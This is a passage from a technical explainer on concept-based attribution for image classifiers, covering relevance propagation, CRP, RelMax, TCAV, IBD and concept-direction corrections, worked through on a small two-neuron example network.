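The decomposition of relevance into activation and context predates its use for subspaces and goes back to the relevance model of deep Taylor decomposition. Montavon and colleagues built this model in two versions. In the first, they trained a small auxiliary network to predict the relevance. In the second, which required no training, they wrote the relevance as the pooled activation multiplied by two factors that they treated as constants. They called the more important factor, a weighted sum of the relevances in the layer above, the "top-down contextualization term". On a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the two versions produced heatmaps of similar quality.

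*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* reduce this to R_k = a_k · c_k, with c_k positive and constant. One can then move c_k inside the ReLU:

R_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j · w_jk · c_k + b_k · c_k)

The relevance now behaves like an ordinary neuron with rescaled weights. It is zero wherever the neuron's sum is zero, so the roots from the one-layer case still work and the same propagation rules follow. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* also derives the gamma rule from this model.

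To repeat the step one layer down, c_j must be roughly constant too. Under the positive-contributions rule,

c_j = Σ_k w⁺_jk · [ max(0, Σ_i a_i · w_ik + b_k) / Σ_i a_i · w⁺_ik ] · c_k

Both works argue that a_j has little influence on this expression because it enters only inside two nested sums, alongside many other terms. The small network has few other terms, yet halving a₁ from 2 to 1 lowers c₁ only from 3.5 to 3. But c₁ also depends on the other activations. Raising a₂ from 1 to 4 at a₁ = 2 switches off h₁ and lowers c₁ to 2. A Taylor expansion compares the input with a root point at which several activations may have changed together, and the argument does not cover that case.

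Sixt and Landgraf's central objection is that no single constant c_k can hold for all inputs, because a different input can produce an entirely different output and so a different amount of relevance. A local constant is possible, but only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning the surrounding set of points with the same gradient, and the method does not enforce this. They tested it on a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and 1,000 random inputs. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input in only 38.7% of cases. In 13.85% of cases, the root point produced the same network output as the input, so it could not explain that output. These results are enough for a counterexample, but the network was tiny and untrained, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in trained models. Sixt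 and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

They also prove that if the root points stay constant within each linear region, deep Taylor decomposition yields a form of Gradient × Input, the method it was meant to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, the theory constrains them so little that it can justify any explanation.

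The subspace formula holds despite this criticism. For a given input, R_k = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ(U_kᵀ c) is a rearrangement of LRP-0 in a linear layer, whether or not c would be the same for other inputs. Chormai and colleagues also do not require c to be positive. The criticism does apply to the choice of rule above the layer, and so to the numbers in c. If the Taylor argument does not justify the gamma rule, then a gamma context vector needs to be justified by tests on actual models. Chormai and colleagues do treat c as constant when they attribute a subspace's relevance onward to the pixels with Integrated Gradients or Shapley values. They fix it at its value for the current input because letting it vary would require running one compute-intensive calculation inside another.

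## Tracing one concept back to the input

The score R_k measures how much a concept added to an output, but not where in the input the evidence for that concept lies. In the basketball photograph, we cannot tell from a high score for one subspace that its evidence lies on the players' outfits. Chormai and colleagues therefore explain a prediction in two steps. They first attribute the output y to the concepts, which gives the scores R_k. They then attribute each R_k to the pixels, as if it were itself an output. This gives a score R_pk for every pair of a pixel p and a concept k. The scores for one concept over all pixels form that concept's heatmap.

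In the small network, we can treat the two hidden neurons as concepts and a₁ and a₂ as pixels. At a = (2, 1), LRP-0 gives the hidden neurons relevances of 3 and 6. In the second step, we run LRP from the hidden layer to the input twice, once starting with (3, 0) and once with (0, 6).

| | a₁ | a₂ | Concept score R_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Through h₂ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 8 | 1 | 9 |

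The first two rows keep apart the −1 and 2 that the ordinary heatmap combines into a₂'s score of 1.

Directions work the same way if the relevance passes through the virtual layer. LRP-0 splits the sum direction's relevance of 7.5 into 5 and 2.5 for the two activations, and the difference direction's 1.5 into 3 and −1.5. The two heatmaps again add up to (8, 1). The same pixel can therefore receive relevance from both concepts, and a concept with a small total can still have large entries of opposite sign.

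### When the concept heatmaps add up

With LRP, the concept heatmaps always sum to the ordinary heatmap. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in fractions that depend only on the forward pass, not on how much relevance it receives. Relevance scores of 3 and 6 therefore give the same total whether they are propagated together or separately. This also holds for the epsilon and gamma rules, and even where a rule loses relevance, because the separate heatmaps together lose the same amount as the combined one.

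Gradient × Input has the same property in a piecewise linear network, such as one with ReLU neurons. The slope of y with respect to h_k is then constant near the input, so the second step only has to differentiate h_k:

R_pk = (∂y/∂h_k) · (∂h_k/∂x_p) · x_p

Summing over k gives the chain rule for ∂y/∂x_p, multiplied by x_p, which is the ordinary score of the pixel.

For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, Chormai and colleagues hold the context vector fixed during the second step. The concept heatmaps still sum to y over all pixels and concepts if both parts of the network return zero when their input is zero. But the sum over concepts at a single pixel generally differs from that pixel's ordinary score.

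A small change to the example shows how. Suppose the output neuron computes y = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 3), which is 6 at a = (2, 1). The Shapley values of the two pixels are 5.5 and 0.5. In the two-step version, the hidden neurons get 1.5 and 4.5, and fixing their context values at 0.5 and 1.5 gives the concept heatmaps (1.75, −0.25) and (3, 1.5). These sum to (4.75, 1.25), so the total is still 6, but a₂ has more than doubled its score. With a₂ alone, h₂ is 1 and the output neuron stays off, so this activation is worth nothing. The approximation values it at 1.5 regardless. (Integrated Gradients happens to match its ordinary heatmap here, because the hidden activations grow in a straight line as the input does. Biases in the hidden layer would bend that line.)

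With LRP or Gradient × Input, we can therefore present the concept heatmaps as a decomposition of the ordinary heatmap, but with the other two methods we can only claim that the totals agree. All four methods must produce K heatmaps instead of one, which takes K times as long. Chormai and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer a fast method such as LRP.

### Concept Relevance Propagation

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method of Achtibat and colleagues, carries out these two steps with LRP and usually takes each channel of a convolutional layer as one concept. To get the heatmap of a channel, it runs the backward pass as usual down to that layer, sets the relevance of every other channel to zero, and continues to the pixels. At the masked layer the propagation rule becomes

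R_i = Σ_j m_j · (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

where m_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The mask selects a channel but not a position, so relevance continues from every place in the image where the filter contributed. In layers where the user has chosen nothing, m_j is 1 for all neurons.

LRP already uses such a mask at the output, where it keeps the logit of one class and discards the rest. CRP also applies masks to hidden layers and can combine several. Achtibat and colleagues compare choosing two channels in the same layer to a logical OR, since relevance may pass through either, and choosing channels in different layers to a logical AND, since relevance must pass through both. The comparison is loose because the heatmaps contain signed amounts that can cancel. Users can pick the channels themselves, but Achtibat and colleagues prefer to rank all channels in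 a layer by their relevance to the prediction and show the highest.

For a single neuron, the explained class can only change the scale and sign of the conditional heatmap. For the second class from the previous section, with logit y₂ = 3h₁, the heatmap through h₁ is (12, −3), three times the first class's (4, −1). A channel has one neuron at each position, so for a channel the class can also move relevance from one part of the image to another.

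Summing a conditional heatmap gives the concept's score for the whole image. This score can differ from what the ordinary heatmap suggests. For a photograph of a dog, Achtibat and colleagues compared channels they identified with fur, eyes and snouts. The ordinary heatmap was strongest around the eye, because relevance from both the eye and snout channels was concentrated there. The fur channel's relevance was spread thinly over the body, but its total was higher than the eye channel's.

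The layer at which one sums relevance also matters, because biases below the channel absorb relevance on the way to the pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, measured this loss for VGG16 on 200 photographs. Over the whole network, biases absorbed an average of 92% of the output under LRP-0 and 16% under the rule that keeps only positive contributions. A score summed over the pixels can therefore be much lower than the relevance the channel received, while summing at the channel's own layer avoids the losses below it.

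One can also restrict the sum to part of the image to find the channel with the most relevance there. Achtibat and colleagues divide an image into small regions of similar pixels and label each with its most relevant channel, producing a map they call a concept atlas. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, channels for a red spot and for black eyes were the most relevant at the head, and two channels for dots covered most of the upper body. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, although the ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head. The red-spot channel also ranked second in a region of the tail where the feathers have a red stripe.

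### Which lower concepts make up a higher one

A channel in an upper layer combines the outputs of channels below it, and the backward pass gives each of them a share of its relevance. To measure how much an upper channel j depends on a lower channel i, Achtibat and colleagues add up the shares passed from j to i over every pair of positions. They repeat this for the lower channels that received the most relevance and draw the result as a graph, in which the width of each connection shows its share of the relevance. In the small network, the graph would connect h₁ to a₁ with a relevance of 4 and to a₂ with a relevance of −1.

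Their example starts from channel 102 in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which they named "animal on branch" after looking at images in which it was relevant. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, they followed the two strongest connections at each step through the two layers below. Some of the lower channels related to the branch ("wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby") and others to plumage ("colorful feathers" and "colorful threads"). The graph supports the name "animal on branch" because it includes channels for both the animal and the branch.

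Such a graph applies to only one image and one class. In another photograph, different lower channels may activate the same upper channel, for example channels that detect fur instead of the bee-eater's feathers, so a single graph does not define the concept. Keeping only the two strongest connections per channel also omits the combined contribution of the weaker ones.

### Choosing example images by relevance

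A conditional heatmap locates a channel's evidence but does not say what pattern the channel represents. The usual way to find out is to collect the images in a dataset that activate the channel most and look for what they have in common, which is known as activation maximization. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which ranks the images by the channel's relevance instead. For each image x they compute

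T(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ)

where i runs over the neurons of the channel, and θ stands for the chosen conditions, including the class to explain. They keep the images with the highest values. A variant takes the largest single R_i in place of the sum, which favours images where the pattern is strong in one spot.

The two rankings differ because relevance is activation multiplied by the response of the layers above. If the concept is a₂ in the original small network, activation maximization picks the input (3, 4), where a₂ is 4, over (1, 3), where a₂ is 3. But at (3, 4) a₂ also suppresses h₁, so its context value is 1 and its relevance is 4. At (1, 3) h₁ is off, so the context value is 2 and the relevance is 6, and RelMax picks this input. An image that strongly activates a channel can even give it negative relevance, in which case the image falls to the bottom of the RelMax ranking.

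For one channel that responds to watermarks, the images with the highest activation suggested white strokes in general, while the RelMax images suggested written characters. Activation maximization finds images that strongly activate the channel, whereas RelMax finds images where the channel raised a particular score. Since the choice of class is part of θ, one channel can have a different set of RelMax examples for each class. Each set helps show how the network uses the channel for that class, but a reader who sees only one set may mistake a general-purpose channel for a specialised one.

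Achtibat and colleagues use the conditional heatmap to hide the irrelevant parts of each example, which makes the common pattern easier to see. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind CRP, the examples are collected once per model, and each new prediction then takes a quick calculation. Its researchers have since applied CRP to models that outline or locate objects and found channels that focused on the background rather than the object.

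People still name the concepts. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" reflect their subjective reading of the examples. They also acknowledge that several channels may encode one concept together, in which case any single channel's heatmap covers only part of it.

### Similar activations, opposite relevance

Achtibat and colleagues looked for channels that activate on similar things, and so might seem redundant, by comparing activation maps in the last convolutional layer of a version of VGG16 with batch normalisation. For each pair of channels, they computed the cosine similarity of the two activation maps on every one of both channels' example images, then averaged the results. An average of 1 means that the maps always have the same shape.

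One cluster contained channels that respond to buttons and small tiles, with examples that ranged from typewriter keys and telephone dials to roof shingles. Achtibat and colleagues looked more closely at four of its channels, using photographs of a laptop and of a remote control. All four activated on the buttons in both photographs, and their activation maps partly overlapped. The conditional heatmaps were very different:

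| Channel | What its examples show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Mostly positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | A mixture of round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

The network evidently uses the small differences between these channels to tell the two classes apart. Merging the four into a single "button" concept based on their activations would combine evidence for and against the same class. Channel 446 is also useful, since it was highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

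This case depends on a channel's relevance being positive for one class and negative for another. A rule that keeps only positive contributions in every layer would have hidden the sign change, because no channel could then count against a positive output. The published heatmaps show that channels with similar activations can play opposite roles, but they cover too few images to show how often this happens.

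### The human study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people without special training can use these explanations to detect a flaw in a model. They fine-tuned two copies of VGG16, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image. They then showed participants explanations of predictions on images with the border and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. Some participants saw CRP heatmaps with RelMax examples. The others saw an ordinary heatmap from Integrated Gradients, SHAP (an approximation of Shapley values), Grad-CAM (a coarse heatmap computed from the last convolutional layer) or LRP. Each method had its own group of 25 people, recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

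| Method | Said yes when the border mattered | Said no when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Grad-CAM came second overall and Integrated Gradients last. CRP's lead in accuracy over every other method was statistically significant (p < 0.0008). Even so, more than a quarter of the answers in the CRP group blamed the border when the model had not used it. People in every group found it easier to recognise the border's influence than to rule it out.

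Participants' confidence and clarity ratings had little to do with their accuracy. The Integrated Gradients group reported the highest confidence, about 77%, but its accuracy was close to chance. The CRP group reported about 76% confidence. Participants rated the detailed heatmaps of Integrated Gradients and LRP as the clearest and CRP as the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that the amount of information and the time needed to go through it may have overwhelmed some participants.

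They also name three factors that could have affected the outcome. Participants may have differed in their technical background, and people on the platform may work on unrelated studies for hours, which can lower their performance. All participants also knew in advance which artifact to look for. In practice, someone who checks a model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, and the study does not show that CRP would help them find out.

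Only the CRP group saw example images, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from splitting the heatmap and how much from the examples. Achtibat and colleagues also write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. If they chose this number after seeing results, the p-values are too small, although a gap of 14 to 20 percentage points over Grad-CAM is still large.

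### Having a language model describe the concepts

Somebody still has to look at the examples, name each channel and combine the findings into an explanation. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger et al., 2025) uses GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, for this work. The model first receives a channel's example images and names the pattern they share. It then receives the original image with the channel's heatmap and explains how the pattern appears there and how it relates to the predicted class. Finally, it briefly summarizes the descriptions of the five most relevant channels. For this last step it receives only the text, with an instruction to add nothing new.

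For a photograph that VGG16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary attributed 40.62% to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes with distinct edges, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture and 8.14% to round openings, which matched the lizard's eye. These percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of the five selected channels' relevance, not of the whole prediction, to which the layer's other channels may also have contributed. A reader could easily mistake 40.62% for the share of the whole prediction that rests on "lizards".

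The verbal explanations can also include guesses about why the network uses a concept. In a photograph of a cheeseburger, the third most relevant channel had example images of parallel wooden sticks and matchsticks, and its heatmap covered the French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries look like the sticks and reinforce the prediction because they often accompany a cheeseburger. The resemblance is visible in the images, but the claim about why the network uses it is a guess from general knowledge. The prompt encourages such guesses by telling GPT-4o to look for things that commonly occur together.

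Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge the texts for eight images. The volunteers agreed that 78% of the concept descriptions named a pattern common to the examples, but that only 61% identified the highlighted part of the original image. Agreement that the explanation was useful was 92% for the most relevant channel, compared with 56% to 58% for the channels ranked second to fifth. Kůr and colleagues conclude that the lower-ranked concepts may clutter an explanation without adding much. Participants found 75% of the summaries helpful, but only 33% of them more helpful than the separate descriptions.

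Participants rated how convincing the texts seemed. The questionnaire had no comparison group and no task with a right answer, and in the border study the most confident participants were the least accurate. The ratings therefore support the claim that the texts are readable and mostly fit the images, but they don't show whether the texts help people understand the model correctly.

### From a region of the image to its channels

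CRP traces the relevance that passes through a chosen channel back to the pixels. We can also choose a part of the image and ask which channels carry its evidence. Gibaru and Nyiri answer both questions with one table, which has a row for each channel and a column for each image region. A row, spread out over the pixels, is that channel's CRP heatmap. A column shows how much of a region's relevance passed through each channel. The row and column totals are the ordinary LRP scores.

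The table at the start of this section has the same form. Under LRP-0, the column for a₂ contains −1 and 2, and it makes little sense to say that h₁ carried −100% of the evidence and h₂ carried 200%. With the positive-contributions rule, h₁ passes 3 to a₁ and nothing to a₂, while h₂ still passes 4 to a₁ and 2 to a₂. All of a₂'s relevance now goes through h₂, so the column can be read simply as shares, but it no longer shows that h₁ suppresses a₂. Gibaru and Nyiri use rules of this non-negative kind. One can then regard relevance as a random walk from the output back to the pixels, with the propagation rule's fractions as the step probabilities.

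This view also gives a fast way to compute a column. Gibaru and Nyiri assign 1 to the pixels inside the region and 0 to the others, then pass these values forward with the same fractions. This avoids running one backward pass per channel. The value at each hidden neuron is the proportion of the neuron's relevance that comes from the region, and multiplying it by that relevance gives the neuron's entry in the table. For a₂, the proportions are 0 for h₁ and 1/3 for h₂, and multiplying them by the relevances 3 and 6 gives 0 and 2.

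A test of the method used VGG16 and 200 photographs of cats and dogs in which the head, body and background were marked. The median head covered 21% of the image but received 51% of the pixel relevance, and 2.5 times as much per unit of area as the body. In the last convolutional layer, half of the head's evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels, compared with 65 channels one convolutional block earlier. The ten leading channels for the head and the ten for the body had a median of three in common, so the network seems to recognise the two parts largely through different channels. A second non-negative rule gave similar but more diffuse results, with half of the head's evidence passing through 31 channels instead of 24.

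The sample favours well-framed animals. Gibaru and Nyiri went through 581 photographs to find the 200, and in most of those they rejected, the crop cut off the head, or the head or body was too small.

Their theory derives LRP from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. Among all flows that conserve relevance, LRP is the one that deviates least from a chosen set of reference proportions. Each LRP rule corresponds to a different reference, however, so the derivation does not settle which rule to use, and the choice matters for this table. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the pixel heatmaps for VGG16's top two classes on 50 photographs. The positive-contributions rule ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes (a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.76 for LRP-0). Under that rule, the channels that carry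 the relevance of a dog's head may therefore be much the same whichever breed is being explained. Gibaru and Nyiri also caution that the shares describe the flow of relevance under the chosen rule and are not a causal test of the channels. The 24 channels could carry half of the head's relevance even if the network would give nearly the same answer without them.

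## Choosing concept directions, and why the rest of the basis matters

CRP usually takes each channel as one concept. This is convenient because every convolutional network already has channels, and they are perpendicular, so their relevances add up without correction. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) still uses this approach with models that outline floods and detect cars in drone images. But *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) points out that one channel typically responds to more than one concept, and that the information about one concept is typically spread over several channels.

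Both problems can occur at once in the small network. Suppose that stripes in an image raise a₁ by 1, and bright light raises both a₁ and a₂ by 1. A striped image in bright light then has the activation vector (2, 1). LRP-0 gives a₁ a relevance of 8, but half of a₁'s activation comes from stripes and half from light, so each concept accounts for 4. The relevance of 1 at a₂ comes from light alone. Stripes therefore contribute 4 to the output and light 5, and neither number appears in the neuron scores (8, 1). To calculate these contributions, we need to know that stripes correspond to the direction (1, 0) and light to the direction (1, 1).

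### Matching channels to labelled pixels

Channels are still much better than random directions, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed in *Network Dissection*. Their method, NetDissect, finds the concept that best fits each channel, and it needs images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of such images, Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

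For each channel, NetDissect finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It scales the channel's activation map up to the size of the image, marks the positions above this level, and compares the marked area with the pixels labelled for a concept:

IoU = (area marked in both) / (area marked in either)

The channel counts as a detector for the concept if this ratio, the "intersection over union", is above 0.04. A channel can pass this low threshold for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match, which hides the others.

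Researchers compared channels with other directions by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotated layer holds the same information, and the layers above could undo the rotation and return the same output. But the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one direction fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to align concepts with channels, though some other set of directions might match concepts even better.

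Chormai and colleagues form each subspace from all the channels that share a label. In the VGG16 layer they use most, the 512 channels have 114 different labels, but only 51 pass the threshold. They ignore the threshold so that every channel belongs to some concept. The resulting subspaces are perpendicular and cover the whole layer, but many of the labels are weak matches.

### Training directions on labelled examples

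In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the user defines a concept by example. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a second set of random images. Some of their experiments used only about 30 concept images. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. For an image with activations a, the classifier computes v · a + b and assigns the image to the striped set if this is positive. The vector v, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

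The CAV captures whatever distinguishes the two sets, even if the user did not have it in mind. Kim and colleagues trained one on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the suits and ties that CEOs wear.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, train similar classifiers for 660 objects and object parts from Broden, at the layer just before the output. The score for a class is linear there, w · a plus a bias, so the class's weight vector w is also its context vector. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) writes this vector as a sum of concept vectors q_i and a residual r:

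w = s₁q₁ + … + s_nq_n + r

The coefficients s_i must be positive, and the residual r should be as short as possible. IBD builds the sum greedily. At each step it tries every remaining concept, recomputes all the coefficients, and adds the concept that leaves the shortest residual. Concept i then contributes s_i(q_i · a) to the class score, and the residual contributes r · a.

For one image that a network classified as a topiary garden, the largest contributions were hedge (20.99%), palm (7.57%) and tail (6.60%), and the residual was 45.97%. For a living room, wall contributed 24.8%, sofa 9.3% and table 6.25%, with a residual of 40.2%. The residual shows how much IBD leaves unexplained, and in both cases it was larger than any concept's contribution. The ban on negative coefficients may add to the residual. Zhou and colleagues imposed it because people find the absence of a concept harder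 to understand than its presence.

One vector per concept may also be too coarse. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted a separate concept vector to each image and studied how the vectors were distributed. A network may represent nearby and distant cars differently, while its vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlap. A single vector they trained on 50 to 100 images already averaged out the smaller sub-concepts. A subspace with several dimensions can represent these variants together.

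### Finding directions without labels

Labelled examples can only be used to find concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability (CRAFT) and Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) instead extract recurring patterns from the activations, and people then inspect and name these.

| Method | What goes in | What it optimises | What comes out |
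|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Activations of segments cut from images of one class | Closeness of the members of each cluster | Clusters of similar segments, which can serve as the examples for a CAV |
| CRAFT | Non-negative activations of image crops | Accuracy of the activations rebuilt from non-negative amounts of a few non-negative directions | The directions, and the amount of each in every crop |
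| MCD | Activation vectors from many images | A sparse combination of other vectors that rebuilds each vector | Groups of vectors, with one subspace per group |

Clustering puts each segment in one cluster, so a segment that shows stripes in bright light cannot be an example of both stripes and bright light. Non-negative factorisation can assign it an amount of each. Chormai and colleagues cite work in which factorisation described the model more faithfully than clustering did. In MCD, vectors from the same subspace tend to end up in the same group because they can be combined to rebuild each other.

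Different sets of directions can reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose that a₁ is at least as large as a₂ in every image. Then every activation vector can be written exactly as a sum of non-negative multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 1), or of (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the vector (2, 1) contains one unit of (1, 0) when we use the first pair and two units when we use the second.

It is unclear whether labels make directions easier to interpret. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) compared directions learned with and without labels on two measures of interpretability. Those learned without labels did better on one measure, and those learned with labels did significantly better on the other.

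### Sensitivity and relevance

Once TCAV has a direction, it measures how fast the class score y would change if the activations moved a little way along it:

S = v · ∇y

Here ∇y is the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's activations. Kim and colleagues call S the conceptual sensitivity. For Gradient × Input, the context vector c is this gradient, so S is the second factor in the relevance formula R = (v · a)(v · c). TCAV leaves out the first factor, which measures how much of the direction the input contains.

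Sensitivity can therefore be high for a concept that is absent. In the table, c is (4, 1) for all three inputs to the small network, so the direction (1, −1)/√2 always has a sensitivity of 3/√2, about 2.12. Its relevance falls from 1.5 to −0.75 and is 0 at (1.5, 1.5), where the two activations are equal.

| Activations | Component along (1, −1)/√2 | Sensitivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.71 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
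| (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |
| (1, 1.5) | −0.35 | 2.12 | −0.75 |

Kim and colleagues describe a whole class by its TCAV score, the fraction of its images for which S is positive. If the three inputs in the table made up a class, the score would be 1, the maximum, even though the direction raised the output for only one of them. The score also ignores the size of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores as high as one with a large effect. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead.

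A classifier produces a CAV even for two random sets of images. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random images, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. This tests whether the response has a consistent sign, not whether the concept contributed to any prediction.

We use sensitivity to predict whether adding stripes to a photograph of a plain horse would raise its "zebra" score, and relevance to measure how much of a photograph's existing score comes from stripes. However, the sensitivity S only covers small changes. For example, at a = (1, 3), h₁ is off and the sensitivity to (1, −1)/√2 is 0, but adding the full vector (1, −1) gives (2, 2), which switches h₁ on and raises the output from 8 to 10.

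Activation alone is not a good substitute for relevance either. Heydari and colleagues removed channels from their models in different orders and recorded how the output changed. Ranking channels by activation was only slightly better than a random order, while LRP and gradient-based rankings did clearly better.

### How the other directions change a score

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, as Kim and colleagues note. In that case, the formula for perpendicular subspaces does not divide the output correctly, and the score of one direction depends on which other directions we include.

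In the small network at (2, 1), neuron 1 is the direction (1, 0). Paired with neuron 2, it has relevance 8, and neuron 2 has relevance 1. Now pair it with (1, 1)/√2 instead. We have to write the activation vector as a combination of the two directions:

(2, 1) = 1 · (1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2

The output responds to (1, 0) at a rate of 4 and to (1, 1)/√2 at a rate of 5/√2. The relevances are therefore 1 · 4 = 4 and √2 · 5/√2 = 5, which are the scores for stripes and light from the start of the section. Neuron 1's score has halved, although its activation, the network and the context vector have not changed. The second direction now accounts for one of the two units in a₁, leaving one for neuron 1.

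If we project onto each direction separately, we get 2 · 4 = 8 for the first and 3/√2 · 5/√2 = 7.5 for the second. These add up to 15.5 instead of the output, 9, because we have counted the shared part of the two directions twice.

Chormai and colleagues needed a correction to include IBD in their comparisons. They put the K concept vectors in the columns of a matrix U and compute its pseudo-inverse:

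U⁺ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

This requires that no concept vector is a combination of the others. The activation vector then splits into a part that the concepts can express and a remainder that they cannot:

a = UU⁺a + a_⊥

The entries of U⁺a are the amounts of each concept vector that together rebuild the first part. If u_k is column k of U and u_k⁺ is row k of U⁺, the relevances are

R_k = (u_k⁺ a)(u_kᵀ c) and R_⊥ = a_⊥ · c

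and they add up to the total relevance of the layer. For the pair above, U⁺ has rows (1, −1) and (0, √2), so the amounts are 1 and √2 and the relevances are 4 and 5. There is no remainder, because two directions span the whole plane.

However, UU⁺ is a symmetric matrix, so one can also write the same projection as (U⁺)ᵀUᵀa. Chormai and colleagues give both versions, and the relevance formula that they print follows from the second:

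R_k = (u_kᵀ a)(u_k⁺ c)

This version projects a onto each concept vector and applies the correction to the context vector instead. The first factors are now 2 and 3/√2, the second factors are 3 and √2, and the relevances are 6 and 3, which also add up to 9. IBD works this way, since it divides the class's weight vector among the concepts, though it restricts the coefficients to positive values. If the concept vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, then U⁺ = Uᵀ and the two versions agree.

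When two concept vectors are almost parallel, the correction can produce very large scores that cancel. For example, (1, 0) and (10, 1) point less than six degrees apart. The activation vector (2, 1) equals −8 · (1, 0) + 1 · (10, 1), so the first formula gives relevances of −32 and 41. They still sum to 9, but the −32 doesn't show that the first concept strongly opposes the prediction. Chormai and colleagues warn that the corrected scores are not guaranteed to be positive, even if a and c point in the same direction.

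If there are more directions than neurons, as is common with sparse autoencoders, the activation vector can be decomposed in infinitely many ways and the formula above no longer applies.

### Detecting a concept and adding it

The two versions of the correction suit different kinds of concept vector. A pattern describes how the activations change when the concept appears, while a filter describes how to tell from the activations whether the concept is present. Haufe and colleagues used these terms to draw the distinction for brain-imaging data in 2014, and Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017).

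The example from Kindermans and colleagues uses the same numbers as the stripes and light example. Stripes add (1, 0) to the activations, so (1, 0) is the pattern for stripes. But a₁ alone is a poor detector for stripes, because light raises it too. The filter (1, −1) computes a₁ − a₂, which removes the effect of light and leaves exactly the amount of stripes. It puts a weight of −1 on a₂ even though stripes have no effect on a₂. Kindermans and colleagues call anything that the filter has to cancel a distractor. If light added (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), the best filter would be (1, −0.5), but the pattern for stripes would stay the same.

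A CAV consists of the weights of a classifier, so it is a filter, but TCAV treats it as a pattern by measuring how the output changes when the activations move along it. This can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose that light adds (5, 1), so that the filter for stripes is (1, −5). With c = (4, 1), the response along this filter is 4 − 5 = −1, but adding stripes raises the output at a rate of 4.

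For relevance, we need the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and the pattern to measure how the output responds to it. If w is the filter and p the pattern, scaled so that w · p = 1, the score is

R = (w · a)(p · c)

In the original example, light adds (1, 1). At a = (2, 1), the filter measures one unit of stripes and the output increases at a rate of 4 per unit of the pattern, so the relevance is 1 × 4 = 4. This is correct, since removing the stripes changes the activations to (1, 1) and lowers the output from 9 to 5. Using the filter, scaled to length 1, for both factors gives 1.5. Using the pattern for both gives 8, because it counts the light in a₁ as stripes.

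The pseudo-inverse U⁺ supplies whichever vectors are missing, filters or patterns. If the columns of U are patterns, the rows of U⁺ are the matching filters, and the first version of the correction applies. If the columns are filters, as in IBD, the rows of U⁺ serve as patterns, and the second version applies. With the filters (1, −1) for stripes and (0, 1) for light, the pseudo-inverse recovers the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the relevances 4 and 5. But this only works if the set includes a filter for the distractor, which here is light. With the stripes filter alone, the pseudo-inverse returns (1, −1)/2 as the pattern, stripes get a relevance of 1.5, and the other 7.5 goes to the remainder. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions and a few dozen labelled concepts, many distractors will have no filter.

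One can instead estimate the pattern from data. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the formula

p = cov(a, t) / var(t)

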